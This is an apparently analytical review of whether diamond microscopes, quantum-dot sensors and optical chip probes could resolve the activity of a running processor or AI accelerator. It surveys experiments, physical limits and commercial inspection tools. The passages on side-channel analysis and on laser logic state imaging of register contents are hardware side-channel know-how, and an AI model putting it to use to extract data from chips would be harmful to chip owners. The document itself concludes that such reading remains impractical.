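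Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis*, examined two Apple A12 packages, one good and one faulty. The A12 is an iPhone processor that includes a GPU and a circuit for running neural networks. The team removed both packages from their boards and sent a constant 100 microamps through each, with neither chip computing anything. In the good package, the current split between two paths. In the faulty one, it followed a single path to a spot where X-ray images later revealed a crack. The team works at QuantumDiamonds, which makes the microscope, and mentions side-channel analysis as a possible future use.

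### Measuring fast signals

Most wide-field diamond microscopes can measure only fields that are steady or change up to about a thousand times a second, as Karlson, Kehayias and colleagues (2024) explain in *Quantum Frequency Mixing using an N-V Diamond Microscope*. Methods for measuring faster changes use microwave pulses to make the NV centres respond to a chosen frequency or moment. The camera can then be slow, because each centre holds the result until the laser reads it out.

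Karlson and colleagues measured alternating fields at up to 70 megahertz by borrowing a principle from radio receivers. A radio mixes an incoming signal with a second wave to move it to a frequency that the receiver can handle. Here the NV centres do the mixing. The experimenter adds a microwave field whose frequency exceeds the centres' resonance by exactly the frequency of the signal. The two fields together then drive the centres back and forth between bright and dim states at the rate

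R = S × M / f

where f is the signal's frequency, and S and M are the strengths of the signal field and the added microwave field, both expressed as frequencies. In one pixel, S was about 2.3 megahertz, equivalent to a field of about 80 microtesla, and M was about 1 megahertz. At a signal frequency of 4 megahertz, the centres oscillated about 575,000 times a second. At 35 megahertz, the rate fell to about 66,000. Weak, fast signals are therefore the hardest to detect.

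Each image covered 1.5 by 1.5 millimetres and took about five minutes. The sample was a straight wire or a spiral on a glass slide. It carried 80 milliamps and was about 50 micrometres from the diamond. The signal had to stay at one known frequency throughout. Karlson and colleagues point out that in a more complicated chip, the experimenter probably could not control the frequency and strength of the currents, and often would not know them.

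A gigahertz field can drive the centres directly if it matches their resonance. Basso and colleagues imaged the 2.57-gigahertz field of a copper strip this way. The strip's field was too weak to drive a visible oscillation alone, so they drove the centres with a stronger field from a wire loop and measured how much the strip's field changed the oscillation rate. They mapped an area 340 micrometres across in 357 seconds, from about 30 micrometres away, and could detect a field change of about 0.5 microtesla. The full measurement used 128 pulse lengths, with 100 camera exposures for each and 250 pulses per exposure, so the strip had to produce the same signal 3.2 million times.

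This method could in principle map emissions at a GPU's clock frequency. The experimenter chooses the frequency by changing the permanent magnet's field. Reaching a clock of 1.5 gigahertz would take a field of about 49 millitesla, compared with the 10.7 millitesla that Basso and colleagues used. The map would show where the clock-frequency field was strong on average over several minutes, but not how it changed from cycle to cycle.

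The fastest measurement comes from a single NV centre. Herb, Völker and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum magnetometry of transient signals with a time resolution of 1.1 nanoseconds*, used the centre like a stroboscope. They triggered a signal, waited for a set delay and applied a pair of microwave pulses lasting as little as 2 nanoseconds in total. The pulses changed the centre's spin by an amount that depended on the field at that moment, and a laser then read out the spin. They repeated this many times, then changed the delay to sample the next moment.

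A typical trace needed about ten million repetitions for each point and took about an hour and a half. In one test, about 30 microtesla of noise still remained. The signals came from a waveform generator and imitated the fields of tiny magnetic memory elements. A signal can have any shape, but it must repeat and stay synchronised with the sensor. For the example language model, one pass takes at least 3.3 milliseconds, so ten million identical passes would take more than nine hours. Those passes would measure the field at only one moment in the pass and one place on the chip.

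Two studies from 2026 tried to make imaging faster. In *Rapid and high-sensitive NV-based microwave field imaging via digital lock-in amplification*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the microwave frequency in a regular rhythm, so the red light flickered at a known rate. Software kept only the part of the camera's signal that followed this rhythm, which removed most of the noise from the laser and the camera. With this method, called lock-in amplification, they recorded a full image in seconds, with a resolution of 1.6 micrometres and noise of 126 nanotesla after one second of measurement.

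Their sample was a simple metal strip carrying a steady microwave signal at 2.87 gigahertz. They also located a deliberate break in a circuit. The improved microscope produces an image more quickly, which helps an inspector who wants to test many chips. However, the signal still had to stay the same while the instrument stepped through its frequencies, and an exposure of several seconds is far too long to capture a single pass through a model.

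In *High-resolution wide-field magnetic imaging with sparse sampling using nitrogen-vacancy centers* (2026), Liu, Tian and colleagues proposed measuring only a few points and estimating the rest. In simulations, they reconstructed 10,000-pixel images from 25 measurements, with almost no visible difference from the originals. The method works because nearby points in a smooth field have similar values. But their test fields had only one, two or three peaks and dips. The field close to a processor would have a great many, and no method can recover thousands of unrelated details from 25 measurements. The simulated sensors also relied on an alternating field that kept the same rhythm for more than a hundred microseconds, with microwave pulses timed to match it.

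| Experiment | Signal | Area | Measuring time | Did the signal have to repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlson and colleagues | Up to 70 megahertz, in a wire and a spiral | 1.5 × 1.5 millimetres | About 5 minutes per image | Yes, at a known frequency |
| Basso and colleagues | 2.57 gigahertz, in a copper strip | 340 × 340 micrometres | 357 seconds | Yes, 3.2 million pulses |
| Herb and colleagues | Pulses a few nanoseconds long | One point | About 1.5 hours per trace | Yes, about 10 million times per point |
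| Fu and colleagues | 2.87 gigahertz, in a metal strip | 2,048 × 1,216 pixels | Seconds | Yes, as a steady tone |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated smooth alternating field | 10,000 pixels from 25 points | Simulation only | Yes, in step with the control pulses |

### Machines for chip inspection

Companies are developing diamond microscopes because faults in advanced chips are increasingly hard to find. Manufacturers now stack dies, which blocks the view of infrared cameras, but the magnetic fields that diamond microscopes measure pass through most of the materials in the stack.

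QuantumDiamonds, a spin-out of the Technical University of Munich, appears to be the furthest along. Its machine in Sunnyvale is the first commercial diamond microscope in North America, according to Metrology News' *First Quantum Diamond Microscopy System Lands in US*. The German trade agency GTAI reports in *Munich to Get State-of-the Art Microchip Testing Plant* (2025) that the company plans a €152 million plant and has tested its methods with nine of the largest chip manufacturers, including TSMC and Samsung. In 2026, the European Commission approved €76 million in public money for the plant, about half its cost (Evertiq, *EU clears €76 million German state aid for QuantumDiamonds*, 2026). Investors provided another €15 million (MCQST, *QuantumDiamonds raises 91 million euros funding*, 2026).

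The company has also begun testing high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to the die in AI processors. *QuantumDiamonds targets HBM defects as it develops inline inspection tool* (Wang, 2026) reports that the tests included failures of single vertical connections through the stack. The company does not yet have a machine that inspects whole wafers fast enough for a production line.

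EuQlid, a start-up in Maryland, launched in November 2025 with $3 million and an instrument called Qu-MRI. SiliconANGLE's *Quantum diamond microscope startup EuQlid launches with $3M* (2025) reports a claimed resolution of 1 micrometre and says that the company's software produces field maps in a few seconds. Those seconds do not include the time needed to take the readings.

A Danish-Dutch group is spending 42.9 million kroner (about €5.7 million) on a prototype for industrial laboratories. Innovation Fund Denmark's *Groundbreaking quantum project aims to remove bottlenecks in chip production* describes a three-year project led by the company Diasense, with the Technical University of Denmark developing ways to control the sensors and Eurofins MASER testing the instrument on real faults. The group hopes to show currents in real time with detail finer than a micrometre. "Real time" probably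 means that an engineer could watch the image change, since the aim is to find faults and monitor production, not to follow individual clock cycles.

Diamond sensors have attracted commercial interest but are not yet widely adopted. The *2025 Quantum Diamond Workshop Findings Report* (2025) describes magnetic microscopy as arguably the most commercially advanced use of NV sensors, but finds few American start-ups pursuing it. Chip manufacturers are cautious about new tools, and the report calls for convincing evidence that diamond images are useful in existing workflows. Developers also need to show engineers how to interpret the images and act on them, according to the report.

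Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, Cyberagentur, is funding a public project that more directly concerns reading a computation. *Side-Channel Attacks with Quantum Sensing (SCA-QS)* describes the project as research into whether several kinds of quantum sensors can read side channels from microchips, and how they compare with existing methods. The project aims for level 3 to 4 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which corresponds to a proof of concept or a laboratory test. Cyberagentur says side-channel analysis and quantum sensing had not overlapped before, but Turner and colleagues had already proposed using magnetic maps to detect malicious circuits.

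### AI accelerators

No published experiment appears to have used a diamond sensor to image an AI accelerator while it ran a model. The GA106 and the A12 can both run neural networks, but the researchers sent test currents through them instead. The ring oscillators were working circuits, but they processed no data.

A first experiment would not need a faster sensor. Researchers could run one model in a loop on a thinned GPU, map the magnetic field, and compare the map with those for other models or an idle chip. They would have to fit the diamond where the cooler normally goes and keep the temperature steady enough to subtract the solder bumps' field. The map might show which blocks of the die draw the most current, and a classifier might learn to recognise the workload from the pattern. But the map would average over every pass the model made, and the example model could make about 90,000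 in five minutes.

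## Could quantum dots or optical probes read a processor?

Engineers already use light to read parts of working processors, and on older chips they have timed the switching of single transistors. Quantum dots have so far measured electric fields only on test structures. Both methods can detect voltage even on an idle wire, which a diamond microscope would miss. But like the fastest diamond measurements, the optical methods usually reveal detail only if the chip repeats its activity many times or stops its clock.

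The term "quantum-dot sensor" covers two kinds of instrument. One uses a layer of light-emitting particles that change colour and brightness in an electric field, and a microscope records the change from a distance. The other is a scanning microscope that moves a single dot, mounted on a sharp tip, across a surface.

### Dots that change colour in an electric field

When a quantum dot absorbs light, one of its electrons gains energy and leaves behind a positively charged gap, called a hole. When the electron falls back into the hole, the dot gives off light, and the energy released determines the colour. An electric field pulls the electron and the hole towards opposite sides of the dot. This changes the energy they release, which shifts the colour. It also changes how readily they recombine, which makes the dot brighter or dimmer. Physicists call this the quantum-confined Stark effect. For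 a field E along the dot's axis, the energy of the emitted light is roughly

ξ = ξ₀ − pE + βE²

where ξ₀ is the energy without a field, p describes the separation that the electron and hole have anyway, and β describes how easily a field pulls them further apart.

Kuo, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the Quantum-Confined Stark Effect in Semiconductor Quantum Dots and Nanorods*, tested five kinds of particle as possible sensors for the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. They placed the particles between two electrodes and switched the field between zero and 40 million volts per metre, twice the field between the neighbouring chip wires in the earlier example. The most sensitive particles were nanorods about 12 nanometres long, made of one material that attracts the electron and another that attracts the hole. The wavelength of their light shifted by about 4 nanometres, and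 some became 69% brighter while others became 42% dimmer. Ordinary dots shifted by about 2 nanometres, with no consistent change in brightness.

These figures describe the rods at their best. The rods blink on and off, so the researchers selected stretches of the recording in which a rod was responding strongly. The response also depended on the rod's angle to the field and was weakest at right angles. The same field can brighten one rod and dim its neighbour, so anyone who spread a layer of rods over a chip would have to calibrate each one separately.

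To measure the response time, the team switched the field on and off a thousand times a second and added up the light from one rod over 269,904 cycles. The brightness rose with a time constant of 3.5 microseconds. The electronics that supplied the voltage had the same rise time, so the rod may be faster. In principle, its limit is the few tens of nanoseconds it takes to emit a photon.

The number of photons the rod emits limits measurement speed more than its response time does. This rod's brightness changed by 19%. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons varies by about √N, and it takes about 28 photons for a 19% change to be as large as that variation. Kuo and colleagues therefore estimate that the rod would have to emit more than 30,000 photons a second to measure the voltage every millisecond. To measure it every nanosecond, the rod would have to emit about 28 billion a second,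 but a rod that needs tens of nanoseconds per photon cannot emit even 100 million.

At the slower rate, the rods worked without repetition, and a single 1-millisecond exposure showed whether a field of 30 million volts per metre was on. The 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example runs about ten layers in that time.

In *Ultrafast imaging of terahertz electric waveforms using quantum dots*, Heindl, Kirkwood and colleagues (2022) avoided the delay in emission by measuring how much light the dots absorbed. They coated tiny gold structures with dots and sent in a terahertz pulse, whose field oscillates about a trillion times a second. A laser flash lasting about 150 femtoseconds (0.15 picoseconds) then excited the dots. The field at that moment determined how much of the flash they absorbed, and therefore how brightly they glowed afterwards. The glow lasted about 10 nanoseconds, but the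 camera only had to record its total brightness.

The team filmed the field inside a bow-tie-shaped antenna by delaying the flash in steps of 30 femtoseconds. They also followed a wave along a narrow slit, where it travelled at about half the speed of light. The images had a resolution of about 2 micrometres.

Each frame of the film came from new repetitions of the same pulse, which the laser could produce 10,000 times a second. The fields also peaked at an estimated 1 billion volts per metre, far stronger than those in a chip. The signal grew with the field to the power of 1.9. If this held for weaker fields, the 20 million volts per metre between the two chip wires would give a signal about 1,700 times weaker. Heindl and colleagues hope to image working devices this way, but their gold structures contained no transistors.

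The dots would also be hard to place. A chip's metal and silicon screen most of its electric field, so a layer of dots outside the die would receive little signal. The fields inside the wiring are strong enough, but the metal would block the light going to and from the dots.

Researchers have built light-emitting sensors into simpler devices than processors. *Quantum electrometry in a silicon carbide power device* (2026) describes defects created at chosen places inside a power component and used to map the electric field with 750 volts applied. The defects could measure fields up to about 230 million volts per metre. *Electrical Stark Tuning and In Situ Field Sensing of V2 Silicon Vacancies* (2026) describes similar defects in a diode at very low temperature, where shifts in the colour of their light helped reveal where the field was concentrated. Silicon carbide, unlike silicon, is transparent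 to visible light, and neither device has a processor's dense stack of wiring.

### A quantum dot on a scanning tip

A group at the University of Basel mounted a light-emitting dot on a tip to bring it closer to the source of the field. *Electric-Field Sensing with a Scanning Fiber-Coupled Quantum Dot* (Cadeddu, Munsch and colleagues, 2017) describes the tip, a tapered semiconductor wire glued to an optical fibre. The dot sits 110 nanometres above the wire's lower end, whose 350-nanometre width roughly sets the resolution. A laser makes the dot emit light, which the wire guides up the fibre to a spectrometer that measures its colour.

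The team scanned this tip over a pair of gold electrodes at 4 kelvin (−269 °C). Each point took 21 seconds, and a map of about 190 points took 68 minutes. Stray charges near the dot shifted its colour at random, so the researchers swept the electrode voltage from −40 to 40 volts at every point and used only the βE² part of the response. Nobody could sweep the voltage on a processor's data wires like this. For other samples, Cadeddu and colleagues suggest vibrating the tip and measuring the colour shifts that follow its motion.

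Weak fields are hard to detect because the shift in the dot's light grows with the square of the field. With the measured value of β, a field of 20 million volts per metre at the dot shifts its light by about 480 microelectronvolts, nearly five times the width of the dot's emission line. A field one-tenth as strong shifts it by about 5 microelectronvolts, or a twentieth of the line's width.

Cadeddu and colleagues expect that such a sensor could eventually follow signals at close to a gigahertz, because only the dot's emission rate limits it, but they have not measured signals that fast. Their instrument typically detected 2,300 photons a second. Even the million a second they consider possible would provide only one photon for every 1,500 cycles of a 1.5-gigahertz clock.

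A group at the Jülich research centre in Germany uses a much smaller dot, a single molecule on the tip of an atomic force microscope (Wagner, Green and colleagues, 2015, *Scanning Quantum Dot Microscopy*). The tip hangs from a vibrating tuning fork, and the experimenter varies the voltage between tip and sample. At one threshold voltage an electron moves from the molecule to the tip, and at another an extra electron enters the molecule. Each jump changes the force on the tip, which changes the fork's frequency. A nearby charge on the sample shifts the thresholds, and from that shift the experimenter can work out the local electric potential, in volts.

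Two thresholds are necessary because bumps on the surface shift them too. Maiworm, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Control of Scanning Quantum Dot Microscopy*, calculate the potential as

Φ = V₀⁻ × (ΔV / ΔV₀) − V⁻

where V⁻ is the lower threshold and ΔV is the gap between the two. The subscript 0 marks values from a reference point. In one of their spectra, the thresholds were −1.3 and 4.3 volts. If both fall by 0.05 volts, the gap stays the same and the formula gives a potential of 0.05 volts. If a dip in the surface instead makes both 10% larger, to −1.43 and 4.73 volts, the formula gives zero.

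The instrument resolves details smaller than a nanometre, and Wagner and colleagues used it to detect the field of a single silver atom from 6.3 nanometres away. They suggested that the method could one day read nanoscale memory cells without touching them. Their instrument is the closest one here to what Prezioso and colleagues imagined.

It is slow, however. With the original method, an image of 40,000 pixels covering a square 60 nanometres wide would take 66.7 hours. Maiworm and colleagues designed a controller that follows the thresholds as the tip moves. In simulation, it cut the time to 4 hours. In a real measurement, an area of 26 by 21 nanometres took 50 minutes for each threshold. At 4 hours per 60-nanometre square, one square millimetre of a chip would take about 127,000 years.

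In *Raman-detected quantum dot microscopy for nanoscale electrostatic potential imaging*, Doležal, Sagwal and colleagues (2026) replaced the force measurement with an optical one to make the method faster. They shone a laser at the tip and measured the light the molecule scattered. When an electron entered or left the molecule, the scattered light dropped sharply, by more than a factor of ten in one case. They mapped one threshold around a silver atom in 3 minutes and the other in 30. Their result for the atom's field was within about 6% of earlier force measurements.

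All the Jülich measurements were made at 5 kelvin in an extremely good vacuum, and Doležal and colleagues worked at 6 kelvin. A GPU that gives off hundreds of watts could hardly run under those conditions. The samples were also atoms and molecules on clean silver. *The Theory of Scanning Quantum Dot Microscopy* (Wagner and Tautz, 2019) develops its calculations for mostly flat, conductive samples, whereas a finished chip has an insulating protective layer that keeps a sensor micrometres away from its wires.

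The group nonetheless offers the technology to companies for use on chips. Peter Grünberg Institute's *Measurement of electric potential fields in integrated circuits with nanometer resolution* (2023) lists reading memory devices as a use. It puts the method at technical readiness level 3 to 4 and reports no measurement on a working circuit.

### Looking through the back of the chip

Engineers looking for faults in chips mostly use light, usually from the back of the chip. Silicon lets through most light with wavelengths above about 1,000 nanometres because these photons have too little energy, or barely enough, to free an electron from its bond. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) explains that engineers developed methods for the back because chips were gaining more metal layers on the front, which block the light.

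The wavelength limits how much detail a microscope can show. Two points blur together if they are closer than roughly

d = λ / (2NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For a lens in air, NA is always below 1. With a wavelength of 1,000 nanometres and an NA of 0.8, d is 625 nanometres. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) gives about 750 nanometres for the same lens, which matches a slightly stricter formula, 0.61λ/NA. At the average density of the Nvidia GPU that Oliver and colleagues imaged with diamond, a circle 625 nanometres across covers about 15 transistors.

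A solid immersion lens improves on this. It is a small silicon dome that sits directly on the back of the chip, so the light does not pass through air first, and the NA can exceed 3. With an NA of 3.3 and a wavelength of 1,319 nanometres, d is 200 nanometres, and the best research systems have reached 100 to 150 nanometres. A circle 200 nanometres across would cover one or two transistors on the same GPU, on average, and more where the logic is dense.

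Visible light has a shorter wavelength and would give even sharper images, but silicon absorbs it. Sandia's *Visible light laser voltage probing on thinned substrates* proposes grinding the silicon until it is thin enough for visible light to pass through.

### Photons from switching transistors

Photon-emission microscopes collect the faint infrared light that transistors emit when they switch. The simplest is a camera with a long exposure. Semiconductor Digest shows an image of an IBM System/390 processor taken this way through the back of the die during normal operation. The chip had more than 7 million transistors and had been thinned to 200 micrometres. A long exposure shows which areas are active but not when they switch.

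A camera can also locate particular bits if the chip runs a carefully designed program. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) did this on the RP2350, a small Raspberry Pi processor for embedded devices. The chip ran a loop that repeatedly flipped chosen bits of one register. The rest of the processor gave off far more light than those few transistors, so Plin took a second image during a loop with the same instructions that differed only in which bits it flipped, then subtracted one image from the other.

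Plin took 200 pairs of 100-second exposures, reversing the order from one pair to the next so that slow changes in the camera would cancel. One comparison needed about 11 hours of exposure. The subtracted images showed three small regions whose brightness depended on the chosen bits. Laser tests then found two sites in one of these regions, about 1.7 micrometres apart, that controlled two of the bits. The images could guide this search because Plin already knew which bits were flipping. A bit that holds its value gives off little light, so the method could not simply have read the register's contents.

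A faster version, picosecond imaging circuit analysis, records when each photon arrives as well as where it came from. The chip runs a short test pattern in a loop, and a timer measures each photon's delay from the start of the loop. After many loops, each transistor's photons cluster around the times it switches. Frohmann and colleagues report a timing precision of about 6 picoseconds on fully operational chips.

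IBM invented the method in 1996, according to *Picosecond imaging circuit analysis of ULSI microprocessors* (2002). The American Physical Society (APS) recounts that an IBM team soon used it to measure how far out of step the clock signal was in different parts of a 64-bit processor running at 100 megahertz. *Non-invasive timing analysis of IBM G6 microprocessor L1 cache* (Wilson, Manzer and colleagues, 2000) used it to time individual transistors in the circuits that control writing to a processor's fast memory. These are the clearest cases of an external sensor following single transistors in a real processor.

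The loop is necessary because few photons escape, one for every 230 to 23,000 switches by the earlier estimate. If a gate switches once per loop, collecting 100 photons takes between 23,000 and 2.3 million loops, even with a detector that misses none. A current GPU would probably need more loops, because emission is far weaker at the low voltages of modern chips than at the 2.5 volts of the processor that the IBM team measured in 1997. Engineers partly make up for the weaker emission with superconducting detectors, which *CMOS Integrated Circuit Analysis using Superconducting Nanowire Single-Photon Detectors* (2024) applies to chip analysis.

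### Reading a reflected laser beam

In laser voltage probing, an engineer focuses an infrared laser on a transistor through the back of the die and measures the reflection, so the method does not depend on the chip's own light. The voltage on the transistor changes the number of mobile charges in the silicon, which slightly changes how the silicon bends and absorbs light. The reflected beam therefore varies slightly in strength with the voltage, and a detector can record the waveform. The trade magazine EDFA (2024) called the method the de facto standard for probing chips electrically.

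This method also needs loops, because the reflection changes by only a few parts per million. Suppose 150 microwatts of laser light return to the detector, or about 10¹⁵ photons a second. About 100,000 photons arrive in a 100-picosecond window, and their number varies at random by about 316, or 0.3%. A change of 10 parts per million is about 316 times smaller than this noise, so averaging the noise down to the size of the signal takes around 100,000 repetitions.

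Engineers map a whole area by scanning the laser across the chip and keeping only the part of the reflection that varies at one chosen frequency. If a test pattern makes a circuit switch 50 million times a second, a filter set to 50 megahertz shows every place that switches at that rate. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) points out that this method reveals only circuits that switch periodically.

Another variant, laser logic state imaging, can read bits that are not changing. The experimenter stops the chip's clock, so every register keeps its value, and then varies the supply voltage slightly at a fixed frequency. A transistor that is on responds differently from one that is off, and a laser scan at that frequency shows the difference. *Trojan Awakener* uses this method on FPGAs to check whether someone has tampered with the circuit.

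Laser logic state imaging is the optical method best suited to reading activations, because it can read a number that the chip computes only once. In principle, it could show the contents of a GPU's registers at one moment partway through a layer. But the GPU's clock would have to be stopped during the scan, so the method can't record the GPU while it works. Anyone able to stop the clock could normally use a software copy instead.

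A laser can also disturb the circuit. If its photons have enough energy to free electrons in the silicon, the extra charge can change how a transistor behaves. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) therefore recommends wavelengths above 1,100 nanometres. ASM International, the society that publishes EDFA, warns that smaller transistors are easier to disturb and even damage. It describes photon emission as truly non-invasive by comparison.

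Small transistors are also harder to read. EDFA explains that in chip generations below 16 nanometres, the laser spot often covers several transistors at once, so the detector receives a mixture of their waveforms. When two neighbours have opposite effects on the beam, their signals nearly cancel.

Future chips may block the light altogether. Chipmakers are preparing to move the supply wires to the back of the die to free space for data wires. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) reports that the dense metal there blocks the usual optical methods. Thermo Fisher, which sells electron microscopes, recommends probing with an electron beam instead. The beam gives finer detail than light but needs a vacuum.

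### Electro-optic sampling

Electro-optic sampling also uses a laser, but the light passes through a crystal instead of the transistor. An electric field changes how fast light of different polarisations travels through the crystal. The experimenter sends a very short laser pulse through it and calculates the field at that moment from the change in the pulse's polarisation. Repeating this with different delays builds up the waveform. Silicon lacks the crystal's response to electric fields, so the crystal has to sit outside the chip, where the metal has already screened most of the field.

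Heindl and colleagues used this established method, with a 100-micrometre-thick gallium phosphide crystal, to measure the terahertz pulse they sent into their gold structures. The pulse had to repeat, as it did for the quantum dots.

Chip inspectors use a related technique to find broken connections. They send a terahertz pulse into the wiring and time the echo from a fault, which shows where the wire is damaged but not what data it carries. If the pulse travels at half the speed of light, each picosecond of delay corresponds to 75 micrometres of wire. *Recent Developments in EOTPR Towards a Fully Automated Tool* (White, Alton and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique as well established for packages but little used on dies. The paper presents two cases in which it located a fault within a die, and suggests using it on chips with supply wires on the back.

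Of these methods, only photon-emission imaging and laser probing are used on working logic chips. Neither the IBM processors nor the microcontroller was running a neural network.

| Method | What it detects | Finest detail | Measuring time | Used on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of light-emitting dots | Electric field | About 2 micrometres | 1 millisecond for one rod in a strong field; repeated pulses for anything faster | Test electrodes and gold antennas |
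| Light-emitting dot on a tip | Electric field | About 350 nanometres | 21 seconds per point, at 4 kelvin | Gold electrodes |
| Single-molecule dot on a tip | Electric potential | Below 1 nanometre | Minutes to hours per image, at 5 to 6 kelvin | Atoms and molecules on silver |
| Photon-emission imaging | Switching transistors | About 1 micrometre with an ordinary lens | Up to 11 hours, or many thousands of loops | Running processors |
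| Laser voltage probing | Voltage on a transistor | 100 to 200 nanometres with a solid immersion lens | Many loops, or a scan with the clock stopped | Chips running test patterns; FPGAs |
| Electro-optic sampling | Electric field in a crystal | Depends on the crystal and its distance | Repeated pulses | Terahertz pulses; echoes from faults in packages and dies |

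## How finely and how fast could a sensor resolve a chip?

A magnetic sensor 10 micrometres above a chip's wires can resolve detail about 10 micrometres wide. On a large GPU, a square of that width contains about 10,000 transistors. Moving the sensor closer sharpens the picture far more than increasing its sensitivity does. Sensors fast enough to keep up with a GPU's clock either merge a whole region of the chip into one signal or need the chip to repeat the same activity many times. A sensor array that combined fine resolution with that speed would produce petabytes of data every second.

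### How detail fades with distance

Suppose each wire in a parallel row carries current in the opposite direction to its neighbours. The magnetic field just above the wires rises and falls along the row with period λ, the distance from one peak to the next. Higher up, the fields of neighbouring wires overlap and increasingly cancel.

Laplace's equation determines how quickly this happens. In a space without currents, the field B satisfies

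∂²B/∂x² + ∂²B/∂z² = 0

where x is the position along the row and z is the height above the wires. The two terms are the field's curvature in each direction, and they have to cancel. A pattern that varies as cos(2πx/λ) has a sideways curvature of −(2π/λ)²B, so its vertical curvature must be +(2π/λ)²B. The only solution that weakens with height is

B(z) = B₀ × exp(−2πz/λ)

where B₀ is the strength at the wires. Woodley (2026), in *Applying the convolution theorem to the two-dimensional magnetic inverse problem*, arrives at the same factor from the Biot-Savart law, which gives the magnetic field of any arrangement of steady currents.

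The pattern retains 0.2% of its strength at a height equal to its period. A sensor 10 micrometres up receives 53% of a 100-micrometre pattern, 0.2% of a 10-micrometre one, and about 5 × 10⁻²⁸ of a 1-micrometre one, which is far too little to measure. The field of a single long wire fades more slowly, in inverse proportion to distance, because it combines patterns of all periods, and those with long periods fade slowly. A distant sensor can still detect the wire but cannot distinguish it from a neighbouring wire.

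Electric fields near a chip fade in the same way. Rapidly changing fields do too, because a die about 3 centimetres wide is small compared with a radio wave at the clock frequency. Light can carry fine detail much further, and its wavelength limits how fine that detail can be.

The finest pattern a sensor can detect is roughly the one whose remaining strength equals the sensor's noise, N:

λ_min = 2πz / ln(B₀/N)

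With a field of 20 microtesla at the wires and noise of 20 nanotesla, a noise level Turner and colleagues reached after five minutes with their diamond microscope, λ_min is 9.1 micrometres at a height of 10 micrometres. Halving the height halves λ_min to 4.5 micrometres. To get the same improvement without moving the sensor, the noise would have to fall by a factor of 1,000. Because noise falls only with the square root of measuring time, the measurement would take nine and a half years instead of five minutes.

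### From the field back to the currents

Software that calculates currents from a field map has to reverse the fading. It multiplies each pattern, along with its noise, by exp(2πz/λ). At a height of 10 micrometres, this factor is 535 for a 10-micrometre pattern and about 287,000 for a 5-micrometre one. In the shorter pattern, 20 nanotesla of noise would become 5.7 millitesla, nearly 300 times the field at the wires.

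The usual remedy is to suppress all patterns shorter than a chosen cut-off. *Nanoscale imaging of current density with a single-spin magnetometer* (2016) mapped the current in a platinum nanowire with a single NV centre, using a cut-off of 215 nanometres. A longer cut-off would have removed more noise, but also more detail.

*Optimized Current Density Reconstruction from Widefield Quantum Diamond Magnetic Field Maps* (2024) compares several reconstruction methods on known currents with added noise. With the sensor 0.1 micrometres away, one method gave the best results at every noise level. At 5 micrometres, the amount of smoothing needed changed quickly as the noise increased, and the reconstructions soon deteriorated.

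Neural networks can do better than the standard calculation when the data are noisy or the sensor is far away, according to *Dictionary-Based Reconstruction of Spatio-Temporal 3D Magnetic Field Images from Quantum Diamond Microscope* (Bathla, Parashar and colleagues, 2025). But a network can only fill in lost detail from what it has learned about other circuits. That may be acceptable for finding familiar faults, but it is risky for discovering unexpected activity.

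As with the diamond maps, many different three-dimensional currents can produce the same map, even when it has no noise. One reason, Woodley notes, is that some currents produce no field outside themselves. A coaxial cable, for example, carries current out along its core and back along its sheath, and the two fields cancel outside the cable. Physicists call such currents silent, and adding one to a proposed solution leaves the field map unchanged.

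Stacked wiring causes a similar problem. Suppose a chip has two layers of wires, at depths d₁ and d₂ below its surface. At a height h above the surface, a pattern of period λ has the strength

B(h) = exp(−2πh/λ) × [b₁ exp(−2πd₁/λ) + b₂ exp(−2πd₂/λ)]

where b₁ and b₂ are the strengths at the two layers. The part in square brackets is the same at every height. A second measurement from higher up is therefore just a weaker copy of the first, and one equation can't determine two unknowns. If the layers are 1 micrometre apart and the period is 10 micrometres, a field of 1 unit could come from 1 unit of current in the upper layer, 1.87 units in the lower one, or countless mixtures.

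*The magnetic inverse problem for two stacked layers of sources* (Woodley, Coussens and colleagues, 2025) solves the two-layer case using measurements of the field above and below the stack. The layer nearer to one sensor is further from the other, so the two measurements differ. In a simulation with layers 11 millimetres apart, on the scale of a battery cell, the method recovered both currents with small errors. With more than two layers, outside measurements cannot separate the currents without extra assumptions, and a GPU has more than a dozen metal layers. Garsi and colleagues could estimate depth in their radar chip because they assumed the current flowed in long straight wires. In *Sensitive endoscopic diamond magnetometer for non-contact sensing in confined environments* (2026), researchers scanned a battery and calculated only the total current over all depths.

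Knowing the possible sources in advance makes a field map much easier to interpret. Bathla and colleagues built three layers of tiny coils, each 40 micrometres wide, and first recorded the field of every working coil separately. For each new map, their software looked for a combination of these recorded fields that matched it using as few coils as possible. In examples with two, four and seven active coils, the reconstructed field had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the measured one.

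There were only eight working coils. A GPU's owner could record reference maps by running test programs, but the chip would have vastly more possible sources. Two wires a micrometre apart in neighbouring layers would also have almost identical maps from 10 micrometres away, so a little noise could make the software choose the wrong wire.

### Why fast measurements rely on repetition

Measuring 100 times faster makes the noise at least ten times worse. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, made a diamond microscope four times as sensitive, which by the same square-root rule let them measure 16 times as fast. They still averaged for one to five minutes per map. They were looking for malicious circuits hidden in an FPGA and could detect one whose trigger made up as little as 0.5% of the logic.

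Very short measurements with diamond have a second drawback, because the field has less time to act on the NV centres. A 10-micrometre pixel of the diamond that Oliver and colleagues used contains about 60 million usable centres. With an assumed contrast of 1% and one detected photon per hundred centres, the earlier formula for photon noise gives about 0.7 millitesla for a measurement that consists of one 1-nanosecond reading. That is nearly 50 times the strongest field that Turner and colleagues measured over their chip, and it would take about 2,400 repetitions to reduce the noise to the level of that field.

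NV centres also spend most of their time not sensing. In the experiment by Herb and colleagues, the microwave pulses lasted a few nanoseconds, but resetting the centre, taking the measurement and reading it out took about 2.5 microseconds. A GPU running at 2 gigahertz completes about 5,000 clock cycles in that time. Each readout collected at most about one photon, so a single reading contained almost no information about the field.

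This is why the fastest diamond measurements sample a repeated signal one moment at a time, which engineers call equivalent-time sampling.

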